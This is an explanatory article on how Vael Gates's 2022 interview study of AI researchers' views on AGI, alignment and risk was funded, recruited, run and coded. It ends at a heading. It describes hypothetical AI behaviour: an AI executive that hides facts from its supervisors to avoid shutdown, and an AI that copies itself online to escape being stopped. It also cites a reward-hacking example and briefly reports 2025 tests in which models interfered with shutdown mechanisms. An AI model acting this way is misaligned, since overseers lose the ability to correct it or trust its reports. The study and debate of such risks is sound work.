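# How Vael Gates's 2022 interview study of AI researchers was designed and carried out

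## What the study was, who paid for it and how Stanford was involved

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers by video call about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked what the researchers hoped for and feared from AI, when, if ever, they expected very general AI to arrive, and what they thought of two arguments for why such AI could be dangerous. Gates and collaborators then labeled the answers, counted them and published most of the transcripts.

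Gates came to the subject from cognitive science, with a 2021 doctorate in neuroscience from the University of California, Berkeley, on computational models of how people collaborate. According to Stanford FSI's *Vael Gates*, they also did research affiliated with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI safety. The Stanford fellowship was shared between HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, and CISAC, its center for international security. Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021), a profile from June of that year, mentions a planned "ethnography of AI researchers" whose scope Gates had not yet settled. A year later, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Vael Gates* (2022), the notice for a talk on the results, said the study aimed to find out how AI developers perceive the current and future benefits and risks of their work.

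### The ideas behind the questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In this study it was shorthand for AI general enough to do all current human jobs, including a chief executive's, but Gates kept the definition loose in the interviews. Narrow systems, by contrast, do one kind of task, such as classifying images or translating.

The alignment problem is the difficulty of building AI systems that do what people want. In the Stanford talk, Gates (2022) illustrated it with a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted a program that would win the race, but they rewarded it for points. The program found a corner of the course where it could collect bonuses by going in circles instead of racing. Human values are much harder to write down than the rules of a race, so Gates expected the problem to grow as systems became more general. The *alignment question* in the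 interviews was whether highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and whether this is dangerous.

Instrumental incentives are reasons to pursue something because it helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples include self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a coffee-fetching robot, which can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. The *instrumental incentives question* was whether highly intelligent systems will have reason to avoid being shut off or limited in pursuing their goals, and whether this is dangerous.

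Gates combined the two ideas into one argument. People normally repair faulty software by trial and error, but a system that can plan ahead and has different goals from the ones its designers wanted has reason to resist repair, since that would stop it from reaching its goals. The designers may therefore have only one attempt to get the system right. If it could also copy itself, earn money and act in the world, humans who tried to stop it would be obstacles, and Gates held that this could end in human extinction.

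Gates used semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer plans questions but may reorder them, skip them or follow up. Interviewees did not all get the same questions in the same order, although *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a later survey of experts, suggests they did by citing the study as "structured interviews".

An ethics board (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) is a committee that reviews research on human beings before it starts. Its members check that participants know what they are agreeing to and that the researchers will protect them and their data. NeurIPS and ICML are two major annual machine learning conferences. Machine learning researchers publish much of their important work at conferences rather than in journals, so the conferences' author lists are a convenient way to find people active in the field.

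### Two sets of interviews, and how the counts fit together

Gates ran two sets of interviews. The academic study was the set of 86, which an ethics board oversaw. The board was presumably Stanford's, though Gates did not name it. The other 11 interviews were separate, and when Gates published them in May 2022 as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that this was "not a university-associated project". These 11 interviewees had agreed that Gates could share anonymized transcripts, and Gates paid them more than the academic participants. Six of them had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates chose the other five, who were generally more senior and worked at particular organizations, because their opinions about safety seemed especially useful to hear.

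The published totals look inconsistent until one crosses the two ways of dividing the interviewees:

| | Conference authors | Individually chosen | Total | Transcripts public by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 86 interviews | 86 | 0 | 86 | 72 |
| The 11 interviews | 6 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| All interviews | 92 | 5 | 97 | 83 |

The June 2022 talk covered only the top row. The totals in the bottom row come from *Interviews*, a page on the study's website. Gates's February 2023 account, *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, describes all 97 interviewees as having had papers accepted at conferences, without separating out the five who were chosen individually. The phrase "over 70 interviews" in Stanford's seminar notice does not contradict the figure of 86. Gates had finished interviewing on March 4, almost three months before the seminar, so the phrase may come from an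 early draft or from a count of the transcripts ready at the time.

Merging the two sets can shift the results only by a limited amount. If half of the 86 and all of the 11 accepted some claim, the combined share would be 54 of 97, or 56% instead of 50%. In the talk, Gates reported that about 39% of the 86 had heard of AI alignment, and the later figure for all 97 was 41%, a rise in the direction one would expect. Those percentages correspond to roughly 34 and 40 people, so about six of the 11 must have heard of it, and Gates had remarked that the five chosen individually had thought about alignment an unusual amount. But the talk's figures were interim, and part of the difference could come from relabeling.

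In May 2022 Gates wrote that the academic transcripts would stay private, but by February 2023 Gates's team had released 72 of the 86, one for each participant who gave permission. All 14 missing transcripts are from the academic set, so anyone who counts the answers again using the public transcripts has 84% of the academic interviews and all 11 of the others.

### Money and help

The only sum on record is a grant of $9,900 from the Long-Term Future Fund. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a payout report from the fund, lists the grant to Gates as decided in February 2022 to support "a study on AI researchers' perceptions of safety". It was small for the fund, whose grants in that period averaged about $37,000. The report gives it one line in a long table, without the explanation that the fund gave for some larger grants. The fund is part of EA Funds, a grantmaker in the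 effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often treat advanced AI as a leading danger.

Neither that table nor Gates's retrospective shows which part of the project the $9,900 paid for, though the grant's date fits the interviews. Split among participants, it would come to about $115 for each of the 86 or $900 for each of the 11, and $900 seems too much for an hour's conversation. If the money went to interviewees at all, it probably did not go to the 11 alone, but it could equally have paid for transcription or Gates's time.

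In the retrospective, Gates lists the funders as the FTX Future Fund, Stanford University, two anonymous donors and the Long-Term Future Fund. The list covers several projects, and Gates does not say how the money was divided among them. Most of those projects belonged to the AI Safety Field Building Hub, Gates's own organization, which is named in the study's credits. Gates set up the Hub in July 2022, after the interviews, with money from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Hub supported the counting of answers, the release of the 72 further transcripts and the website.

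Stanford contributed mainly by giving Gates the fellowship and hosting the seminar through HAI. The university is also listed as a funder, but Gates does not say what its money paid for. Tobias Gerstenberg was Gates's faculty mentor, Mary Collier Wilks gave guidance on the interviews, and Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang did most of the labeling. Gates credits Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, with suggesting the idea.

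It is fair, then, to call the 86 interviews Stanford research, though nothing suggests that the university commissioned them or endorsed the conclusions. By Gates's account, the other 11 interviews were not Stanford research. Those 11 interviewees may not have noticed the distinction, because the introduction Gates quoted when a reader asked about the recruitment emails began with Gates's name and Stanford fellowship.

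### Research that was also outreach

Gates wanted to record what AI researchers think and hoped to interest them in alignment. Stanford's pages mention only wanting to understand their views, but Gates stated the other aim explicitly when writing for readers already concerned about AI risk. In the retrospective, Gates describes the overall goal as encouraging machine learning researchers to take more interest in alignment, and would measure success by how many people who otherwise would not have taken up alignment research did so. *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub* (2022) lists the 97 conversations under the heading "1-on-1 AI Researcher Outreach" and invites others to continue them. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates searched the results for signs of which researchers would be receptive, and decided to reach out more to people in reinforcement learning and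 probably less to those in computer vision.

All of these statements date from after the interviews, but the study very likely already aimed to do more than describe researchers' views when the interviews took place. Gates asked many participants whether they would work on alignment, sent some of them further resources afterwards, and wrote to most of them in July 2022 to ask whether the conversation had changed their beliefs.

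Gates thought that AGI would probably arrive within our lifetimes and that alignment could prove hard, and argued for those views during the interviews. In the talk, Gates recalls often pushing back when researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, and debating with those who proposed simply not telling the AI that it could be shut down. Agreeing after hearing a rebuttal is a different kind of answer from agreeing at once. The study's funding and hiring leaned the same way. Both named funds supported alignment work, and the Hub's notice for a job that included helping to analyze the transcripts asked for knowledge of AI safety and for people who had read, or planned to read, the main texts of a course on it. The published credits mention nobody whose task was to argue the other side.

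In Gates's defense, little of this was secret. Gates stated their own views to the Stanford audience and invited listeners to judge the arguments for themselves. The May 2022 release included the approximate script, and 83 public transcripts show where the interviewer argued and what the interviewee said next. The results do not read like advocacy either. Interviewees were split on both arguments, and Gates reported being surprised by how many thought AGI would never happen.

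The study's disclosures had gaps. The recruitment email left out AI safety to avoid biasing who replied, which is a good reason, but it meant that interviewees could not learn from the email what the interviewer hoped for. In the transcript of the Stanford talk, Gates thanks collaborators, the faculty mentor, HAI and CISAC, but no outside funder, and points listeners to the Long-Term Future Fund as a source of grants. Disclosure lets readers allow for a slant in the answers but does not remove it. That slant seems a bigger problem for the percentages who agreed than for the catalog of objections, which a real argument may draw out better than a questionnaire would.

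### Publication

Gates published the 11 transcripts on May 9, 2022, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people concerned about AI risk discuss it. Two interviewees, Michael Littman and David Duvenaud, let Gates publish their transcripts under their names. At Stanford on June 1, Gates presented preliminary results from the 86 interviews.

The fuller analysis took until the beginning of February 2023. Maheen Shermohammed, with help from Gates, wrote a quantitative report on all 97 interviews. It came out alongside a website with the 83 transcripts and an interactive guide by Lukas Trötzmüller that paired the researchers' common objections with counterarguments. Gates had earlier mentioned possibly preparing the work for academic publication, but by the time of the retrospective described much of the Hub's output as resembling research without peer review.

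By then the Hub was closing. FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and Gates had stopped hiring the same month. Gates went on to found Arkose, a nonprofit that offered one-on-one calls to machine learning professionals. Arkose later announced that Victoria Brook would succeed Gates as executive director, and an archived copy of the study's website is now on a site under Brook's name. Arkose (2025) reported calls with 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025. It had arranged 179 of its calls by emailing people with papers at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, much as Gates had done for the interviews. In the same statement, Arkose confirmed that it was closing for lack of funding.

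## Finding and recruiting the researchers

Gates found 92 of the 97 interviewees through the 2021 conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and wrote to them without having met them. In the Stanford talk, Gates first described emailing researchers with papers "accepted" at the two conferences, but in the question period spoke of people with papers "submitted". Both conferences reject most submissions, so a pool of everyone who submitted would be several times larger and would probably include more beginners. Gates seems more likely to have used accepted papers, since conferences publish those with their authors' names and generally keep rejected ones private.

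The *Interviews* page on the study's website describes the 92 researchers as "randomly selected" from submissions. That can be true only of the invitations, since Gates could not choose who replied. It is also unclear whether Gates randomly selected people or papers. Selecting papers would favor prolific authors, since someone with four papers would have four chances of being picked.

### The email

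Gates recalled that the email for the 11 separate interviews followed the usual academic pattern of offering a stated sum for a stated amount of time spent on a survey about some topic. Gates wrote that they were studying how "productive and active AI researchers" perceive AI and the future of the field, and gave two sample questions. One asked about the largest benefits and risks of AI, and the other asked what attitudes or beliefs about AI the recipient would want their colleagues to have.

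Both sample questions came from the interviews, but they represented the conversation poorly. Of the 97 interviewees, 95 have a recorded answer about risks, but only 41 have one about colleagues, a question Gates often skipped. The samples left out the questions about alignment and instrumental incentives, which were central to the interviews.

If the email had mentioned AI safety, researchers who worry a lot about AI, or who are tired of hearing others worry, would have had more reason to reply than most of their colleagues. Audiences at public events suggest how strong such self-selection might be. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people at a Harvard event estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. AI researchers who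 answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The two groups also differed in other ways, and the questions differed in wording and date, so self-selection explains an unknown part of the gap.

Leaving alignment out of the email seems to have worked, since only three interviewees were already doing alignment research, and some of those may be among the five people Gates chose individually. But the email did mention risks in general and was about the future of the field, so it may still have appealed to people who like to speculate about that. Recipients could also look Gates up before replying and might have found Gates's ties to AI safety research.

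### The money, and five people chosen by hand

Gates paid the interviewees, but no published source gives the sum. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran a larger survey in 2023 and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. At that rate, an interview of 40 to 60 minutes would cost $125 to $190, and 86 of them would cost at least $10,750, more than the whole $9,900 grant. In a pilot, people who were offered the $50 responded at a substantially higher rate than people who were offered nothing. Gates did not test different versions of the email, so it is not known how many interviewees the payment brought in.

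Payment mattered most for the five people outside the conference sample, whom the website calls "outside recommendations". Gates expected that they would not have agreed to talk without it.

Five of the 97 researchers were chosen for their views on safety. This is a sensible way to hear good arguments, but it makes the sample less reliable for estimating what the field thinks. The effect is small here. Even if all five had heard of AI alignment, leaving them out would lower the share who had from 41% to 38%.

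### Who replied

Gates recalled, "off the top of my head", that the response rate among the conference authors was usually under 5%. Getting 92 interviews would take 1,840 invitations at a 5% rate and nearly 3,100 at 3%. If that recollection is right, at least about 1,750 researchers got the email and did not take part.

Gates thought this had biased the sample toward friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, to help, or to earn the money. Consistent with this, 82 of the 86 academic interviewees answered the follow-up email of July 2022.

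A random invitation list does not protect against this. Suppose that Gates wrote to 1,840 researchers, that half of them would accept some claim about AI if asked, and that 6% of those who would accept it agree to an interview, against 4% of the others. The sample would then have 55 people who accept the claim and 37 who don't, so the study would report 60% acceptance instead of 50%. The overall response rate would still be 5%, and nothing in the 92 transcripts would reveal the error. This error would be in addition to the usual 95% margin of error for 92 people, about 10 percentage points either way, which covers only chance variation from random sampling.

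The email did not mention alignment, so people's views on alignment probably did not directly affect whether they replied. Indirect effects are harder to rule out. For example, sociable people may be more likely to reply and quicker to agree with an interviewer, which matters more in a conversation where the interviewer argues back than in an anonymous questionnaire.

A low response rate does not prove bias, however, because bias depends on the ratio between the groups' response rates. If the two groups in the example had replied at 18% and 12%, the overall rate would have been 15% and the study would still have reported 60%. Grace and colleagues mention two other surveys in this field. A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues also had a response rate of about 5%, with answers from 327 computational linguists out of a target population of 6,323. A 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by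 Zhang and colleagues had a rate of 20%, with 524 participants out of 2,652.

### Who the interviewees were

Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men, 8 were women and 2 were of another gender. Their median age was about 30, assuming they finished their first degree at 22. Fifty-seven worked in the United States, 9 in Canada, 7 in the United Kingdom and 4 in China. Many had moved for their careers, since only 27 had taken their first degree in the United States. Sixty-six worked only in academia, 21 only in industry, 7 in both and 3 at research institutes.

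PhD students were the largest group, with 38 people. Another 15 were professors, including 10 assistant professors and only 3 full professors. In the talk, Gates described most interviewees as graduate students in about their fifth or sixth year. That seems a little too strong, since the PhD students would make up only 44% of the academic set even if all 38 belonged to it.

The h-index, a rough measure of a researcher's published record, is the largest number *h* such that the person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The interviewees' median h-index was 8. The mean was 14.5, because a few senior people had much higher values. Both figures leave out ten people without a recorded value and one person with an h-index above 200, who did not work mainly in AI.

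The "AI researchers" in this study were mostly young academics in North America and Europe who had published at one of two conferences and were willing to spend up to an hour on a call. Few of them could decide what a large AI company builds or releases. The study also left out engineers who build AI products without writing papers.

This skew comes partly from the field and partly from who answers email. Grace and colleagues used public data to compare random samples of people who did and did not answer their 2023 survey. Women made up about one in ten of each group, so the small number of women in Gates's study mostly reflects the pool. But people in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered as among those who didn't, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. If responses to Gates's email followed the same pattern, the study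 overrepresented students and underrepresented senior and industry researchers relative to the pool.

The sample's makeup matters more for some questions than for others. More senior interviewees were more likely to have heard of AI alignment, so with fewer students in the sample, the share who had heard of it might have been above 41%. Seniority may affect opinions less. In the AI Impacts survey, it made little difference to the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. Some groups are too small for percentages to be meaningful. If one woman changed her answer, the figure for women would move by 12.5 percentage points.

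### Compared with the large surveys

The 2022 AI Impacts survey is a close comparison because it began about three months after Gates's last interviews and recruited authors from the same two conferences.

| | Gates's interviews | AI Impacts, 2022 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | February and March 2022 | June 12 to August 3, 2022 | October 5 to 24, 2023 |
| Pool | 2021 authors at NeurIPS or ICML, plus five chosen people | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS or ICML | 2022 authors at six venues |
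| Participants | 97 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | Usually under 5%, from memory | 17% | 15% |
| Questions | Spoken, with flexible wording | Written, with fixed wording and randomized framings | Written, with fixed wording and randomized framings |

The two groups of participants may overlap. If Gates's 92 conference authors all had accepted papers, about half of them should have been on the 2022 survey's list. At a 17% response rate, about eight of that half would have answered the survey, and probably more, since these were people who answer such emails.

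In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added three conferences and a journal to the original two venues, NeurIPS and ICML. They found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so Gates's decision to use only NeurIPS and ICML probably did little harm.

Apart from their size, the surveys' greatest advantage is that they can measure the effect of wording. Randomly chosen groups get different versions of a question, so any large difference in their answers must come from the wording. In 2023, some participants estimated the chance that machines would outperform humans at every task within a given number of years, while others estimated how many years it would take to reach a given chance. The 50% point was 34 years away in answers to the first version and 17 years away in answers to the second.

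An even larger gap is directly relevant to Gates's question about AGI. The 2022 participants gave a 50% chance that by 2060 unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, but for every *occupation* the year was 2164. Grace and colleagues do not know why answers to such similar questions differ by more than a century. Gates's question is closer to the one about occupations, but Gates introduced it with a description of recent progress. Gates asked only one version, so we can't know how many years the wording added or removed, though Gates could ask people what they had in mind.

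Both kinds of study now describe an earlier state of the field. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), 272 AI experts each chose the three areas of risk that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The area chosen most often was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralization of power (23.5%). These experts were not a sample of conference authors, so their answers cannot show how opinion has changed in the population from which Gates recruited.

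## Running the interview, question by question

Gates held the 40-to-60-minute interviews over Zoom. The 86 interviews ran from February 2 to March 4, 2022, an average of almost four per working day. The 11 interviews continued after March 4. *Interview with cvgig* (2022) is the transcript, under a code name, of one held on March 24.

Gates conducted all 97 interviews alone. This kept the delivery fairly uniform, but with no second interviewer for comparison, nobody can tell how much the answers depended on who was asking.

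### The order of the questions

Gates usually began by asking what area of AI the interviewee worked in, then asked about their greatest hopes and worries about AI and what the world would look like in 50 years or more. Gates then asked the three core questions in order: when AGI would arrive, if ever; the alignment question; and the instrumental incentives question. Next, Gates asked whether the interviewee had heard of AI safety and AI alignment, and what would get them to work on alignment. If time allowed, Gates also asked about policy, colleagues and the public. In many of the later interviews, Gates asked whether the interviewee had changed their mind.

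| Question | Interviewees with a recorded answer, out of 97 |
|---|---|
| What motivates you in your work? | 22 |
| What are the biggest benefits of AI? | 89 |
| What are the biggest risks of AI? | 95 |
| What will the world look like in 50 or more years? | 95 |
| When will AGI arrive, if ever? | 96 |
| The alignment question | 95 |
| The instrumental incentives question | 91 |
| Have you heard of AI safety? | 87 |
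| Have you heard of AI alignment? | 93 |
| Would you work on alignment? | 55 |
| What do you think about AI policy? | 28 |
| What should your colleagues believe about AI? | 41 |
| What does the public think about AI? | 10 |
| Have you changed your mind during this interview? | 58 |

These are counts of people whose transcripts contain something the study's team labeled as an answer. They can differ from the number of people Gates asked, because interviewees sometimes raised a subject themselves.

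Asking about the terms "AI safety" and "AI alignment" late let interviewees judge the arguments before Gates told them that a research community had formed around those arguments. But it also made the meaning of "AI safety" easy to guess, since interviewees had just spent half an hour discussing AI systems that don't do what people want. The interviewee in *Interview with cvgig* said they had heard of AI safety, described it as ways of ensuring that an AI system does what it is supposed to do, and asked whether that was correct. They also said they did not know what AI alignment was, so they were not simply claiming to recognize everything.

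### An early version, and the questions Gates skipped

The script changed early on. Gates interviewed David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, on February 2, the first day of the academic interviews (Gates, 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). Gates told him there would be four sections and named three: motivations for work, hopes and worries about AI, and "external perceptions", which covered colleagues, policymakers and the media. The remaining questions were about Duvenaud's own involvement with AI safety, including how many hours he had spent thinking about it and what he had done about it.

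This version lacked most of the questions that later formed the core of the interview. Gates asked only in passing when Duvenaud expected AGI, introducing it as a "sort of unrelated question", and did not define AGI or describe recent progress. They did not ask him the alignment question or the instrumental incentives question, although Duvenaud raised related worries himself. Gates must have used this version only briefly, because only two of the 97 interviewees lack a recorded answer to the alignment question. They kept the question about motivation somewhat longer before dropping it, which is why 22 people answered it.

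Lack of time explains other gaps. Gates recalled in the Stanford talk that some conversations never reached the instrumental incentives question because the earlier core questions took so long. In the March 24 call, about 18 of the 39 minutes went to whether and when AGI would arrive, fewer than 5 to the alignment question and about 3 to instrumental incentives. Gates seems to have asked about policy, colleagues and the public mostly in early interviews, or when there was time to spare or the interviewee clearly cared about the subject.

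The missing answers to the questions about working on alignment and changing one's mind are more troublesome, because Gates decided whom to ask based on what they had already said. Gates tended not to ask about alignment work if an interviewee thought AGI would never happen or had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. An answer about working on alignment is recorded for 75% of people who accepted the instrumental incentives argument, but only 22% of those who rejected it. Gates also avoided asking people whether they had changed their minds if that seemed very unlikely, especially if they seemed annoyed.

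This was considerate and probably good for the conversation, since it is tiresome to be asked what might persuade you to work on a problem you have just called imaginary. But the people who answered these two questions were friendlier to Gates's arguments than the full sample, so percentages based on their answers don't represent everyone interviewed. Early interviewees are also underrepresented, because Gates asked both questions more often as the study went on.

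The wording of the question about alignment work varied a lot. Gates asked some people whether they had taken any action to address the risks they saw, and others what would motivate them to work on the problem. Someone can answer the second question at length without intending to do the work. Some interviewees thought the question was about safety research in general and said yes because they worked on problems in current systems. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates guesses that people may have thought they were being asked whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing research, and that some may have taken "alignment" to mean ethics.

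### When will AGI arrive?

Before asking about AGI, Gates gave what they called a "spiel". It started with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It then moved ahead ten years to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could write text, translate, and do some coding and mathematics. Gates said progress might continue because of money, competition between nations, newly trained researchers, better algorithms and better hardware, perhaps including optical or quantum computers. AI might then scale up to very general systems, or hit a limit and need a new approach. Gates asked whether, however it came about, there would ever be an AI that could do the work of a chief executive or a scientist, and if so, when.

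Listeners had to treat the previous ten years as a useful guide and imagine that the investment would continue, but they did not have to grant that deep learning would be enough, since Gates explicitly allowed for a new approach. Apart from the possible limit, everything on the list was a reason to expect progress. If Gates had opened instead with the field's history of failed predictions and funding collapses, the listeners might well have given later dates.

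The lead-in didn't persuade every interviewee, though. In *Interview with cvgig*, the interviewee answered that any curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at the start, and that AGI would need many large technical advances. They also said they wouldn't want to see an AI chief executive, which addresses whether such a system would be desirable. The job example made an abstract idea concrete, but it also brought in people's feelings about the job.

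The preceding question may also have influenced the answer. Gates had just asked about the world 50 or more years from now, and when pressed for a date for AGI, the interviewee said "50 plus years". Gates asked whether that meant a hundred years or a thousand, and the interviewee did not know. One transcript can't establish that mentioning 50 years influenced people's estimates, but to rule this out, Gates could have asked for the date first, at least in a random half of the interviews.

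### The AI chief executive

For the alignment question, Gates asked interviewees to imagine that the AI chief executive existed and that its owner had told it to maximize profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates explained that researchers find it hard to turn human values and intentions into mathematical goals that a system can optimize, and that this might still be hard in the future. Gates then asked whether such systems would "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and whether that was dangerous.

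To answer, interviewees had to assume that the AI was already capable enough to run a company, that it worked by optimizing a goal someone had given it, and that today's difficulty in specifying goals might persist. For someone who had said a few minutes earlier that AGI would never happen, the whole question was hypothetical. They could reject the argument because its premise seemed impossible, or accept it as sound reasoning about a machine they believed nobody would ever build.

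The question also combines two claims: that a complicated system will not do exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The first is easy to accept because it is true of nearly all software. The second depends on how large the difference is and what the system controls. Several interviewees objected that perfect alignment is not needed, which in effect accepts the first claim but not the second. Answers to separate questions about failure and danger would have been easier to interpret.

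A profit-seeking company is also a loaded example. The interviewee on March 24 said "I completely agree" to the alignment question, but gave mostly political reasons. They doubted that a society or a company could ever agree on what an AI system should aim for, and worried that powerful people would use it to control others. Those problems are different from failing to convey a goal that one has clearly in mind.

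Gates distinguished between aligning an AI with one person and aligning it with many, and suggested that even one person would have trouble. The interviewee agreed. A strength of the method is that it captured the reasons behind the interviewee's complete agreement, which a questionnaire would have missed. The exchange also shows a weakness, because the follow-up that brought the conversation back to Gates's intended argument supplied the answer before the interviewee gave it.

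### The memo

Before asking the question about instrumental incentives, Gates continued the story of the AI chief executive. The AI has to get human approval for its big plans, and the humans want a one-page memo. It notices that some plans fail because people shut it down. Since one page can't hold everything anyway, it leaves out the information that would make people shut it down. Gates pointed out that nobody had built a desire for survival into this AI. It avoided being shut off because that helped it make a profit.

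Gates found that many researchers were tired of comparisons with the *Terminator* films, and the memo lead-in gave them a mundane picture of the problem, with no malice or self-awareness. But it requires more assumptions than the alignment question does. The AI must be able to plan many steps ahead, predict how its readers will react, and understand that being shut off would interfere with its goal. Its designers must also have failed to make honesty toward its supervisors part of that goal. Anyone who thinks the designers would build in that honesty has a reason to reject the story, and "we won't design it that way" was among the most common objections.

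The story could also steer people toward agreement, because the AI in it has already done what Gates is about to ask about. An interviewee may accept that this imagined system has a reason to hide information, and then find it awkward to deny that highly intelligent systems in general would. Gates could just as easily have told a story in which the AI hands over an honest memo and accepts the decision.

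The March 24 interviewee resisted the setup, saying the answer depended very much on the goal and calling it "pretty ridiculous" to have an AI chief executive maximize profit instead of people's happiness. They also thought simple goals would produce many harmful consequences in large systems. It is not obvious whether this counts as accepting the argument, and Gates asked about AI safety next without pressing for a yes or no.

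Gates later put the same questions to the audience of the Stanford talk, who typed their answers into the chat. None of the replies that Gates read out rejected the instrumental incentives argument, though one person agreed about the incentive but was unsure of the danger. The interviewed researchers had been much less inclined to agree. The difference may be partly because the audience had first listened to more than 20 minutes of argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. But they had also chosen to attend and could see one another's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the presentation. Still, it suggests that the interviews, though steered, left more room for disagreement than the talk did.

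### Arguing back

Gates often replied to objections before moving on. When researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates answered that an AI with human-level reasoning might know about their plan and put barriers in their way. For example, it might copy itself onto the internet, where it would be much harder to stop. Some researchers proposed not telling the AI that it could be shut down. Gates replied that a system operating in the real world would work this out, much as it would notice that people die.

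Some researchers said that humans have alignment problems too. Gates wanted to discuss what makes AI different: most people have less power than a very general AI would, people share a biology and often a culture, and we have the chance to decide an AI's goals because we are building it. Gates answered the view that machines could never be creative by arguing that evolution had produced human creativity and that human engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution.

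These replies could expose the reasons behind an answer. If someone relied on an off switch, for example, Gates could ask whether they had considered an AI that anticipates its use. Follow-ups could also correct a misleading answer. Duvenaud first estimated that expensive AI systems would match people in some intellectual work in five or ten years, with rapid change another five or ten years later. When Gates summarized this as 10 years for expensive AGI and 20 for cheap AGI, Duvenaud explained that he had given the single most likely dates in a lopsided distribution, and that the real figure was probably 10 or 20 years later. A questionnaire would have recorded only his first answer, which by his own account was probably at least a decade too early.

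Interviewees also corrected Gates. In one of the 11 interviews, Gates suggested that a model like GPT-3 could be trained on the writing of a single personality, given enough data. The interviewee replied that this would take a very, very large amount of text and asked whether Gates had any idea how much.

The answers may partly reflect Gates's skill in debate or the interviewees' politeness. Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, 9 also gave a date for it. The study's team checked four of these transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation. Gates may have persuaded these people, or they may have used "never" loosely to mean "not for a very long time" and become more precise through the discussion. Four of the nine put AGI more than 200 years away, which fits the second explanation fairly well. The other five gave earlier dates, two of them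 within 50 years, and those look more like real changes of mind.

Interviewees could pick up smaller signals too. When Gates responded to one of Duvenaud's predictions by repeating that we would be "horrified by the future", Duvenaud said the reaction made him feel like "some sort of outlier". He felt this way despite having spent hundreds of hours thinking about the subject. Someone who had first heard these ideas 20 minutes earlier would have had less basis for confidence in their own views.

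In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compared the interviews to therapy and wrote that the relationship between two people affects how open they are to a discussion, apart from how persuasive the arguments are. Gates thought it had helped to come across as friendly, know the subject and have a Stanford position. These are advantages for outreach but a source of error in measuring opinion, since an interviewee might agree just to keep the conversation pleasant. Gates raised this directly on March 24, when an interviewee said they had enjoyed the interview. Gates remarked that people often said so and wondered, "are you lying?"

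Some evidence suggests that the politeness effect was not strong. That same interviewee said they had not changed their mind about anything, and of the 58 people with an answer to that question, only 24 said they had, even though Gates tended to skip the question with people least likely to say yes. Many interviewees also told Gates directly that they rejected the core arguments. But the size of the effect can't be estimated from the study. To measure it, Gates would have needed to get written answers from some interviewees before the discussion and compare them with what they said afterwards.

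Some interviewees wanted to talk about consciousness, and Gates tried to steer them away from it, reasoning that an AI could be dangerous without being conscious. This saved time for the planned questions, but the transcripts probably contain less about consciousness than the researchers would otherwise have said.

### February and March 2022

The interviews took place just before a run of new AI models, so the researchers' dates for AGI record their opinions before those releases. In April and May 2022, companies released or described several systems that Gates presented to the Stanford audience as signs that AI was becoming more general. They included the language model PaLM, the image generator DALL-E 2 and Gato, a single network from DeepMind that could play video games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. During those two months, the date that the forecasting website Metaculus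 predicted for a weak form of general AI moved earlier, to 2030. ChatGPT followed in November. Some of the researchers were unfamiliar with GPT-3, the most advanced system in Gates's lead-in, but it is hard to imagine researchers a year later being unfamiliar with its successors.

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, about three weeks into the academic interviews. Gates noted that interviewees mentioned the war and that it may have made the world seem less stable to them. The war could have made people more willing to believe in catastrophes, or it could have made AI seem a minor worry next to nuclear weapons. Some interviewees said that other large-scale risks were more dangerous than AI. Comparing interviews from before and after the invasion would not isolate the war's effect, because Gates was also changing which questions to ask.

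Some researchers said they would need to see examples in current systems before they would work on alignment. Gates had no example of instrumental incentives to offer them, and said in June 2022 that such incentives did not arise in the systems of the time. However, in tests published in 2025, some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. An interviewer who repeated the study now could describe those tests instead of the memo.

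## Turning the transcripts into percentages

Calculating percentages from 97 wandering conversations required deciding what each person had said. Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang made most of those decisions, tagging passages of the transcripts in MAXQDA, a program for marking up text. A tag is a short label, such as "valid" or "won't design loss function this way", that lets researchers count similar answers together. Gates did some of the tagging and occasionally corrected Huang's. Maheen Shermohammed then counted the tags and wrote up the results. In *“AI Risk Discussions” website* (2023), the announcement of the release, the team called Huang's work laborious.

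### How far to trust the tags

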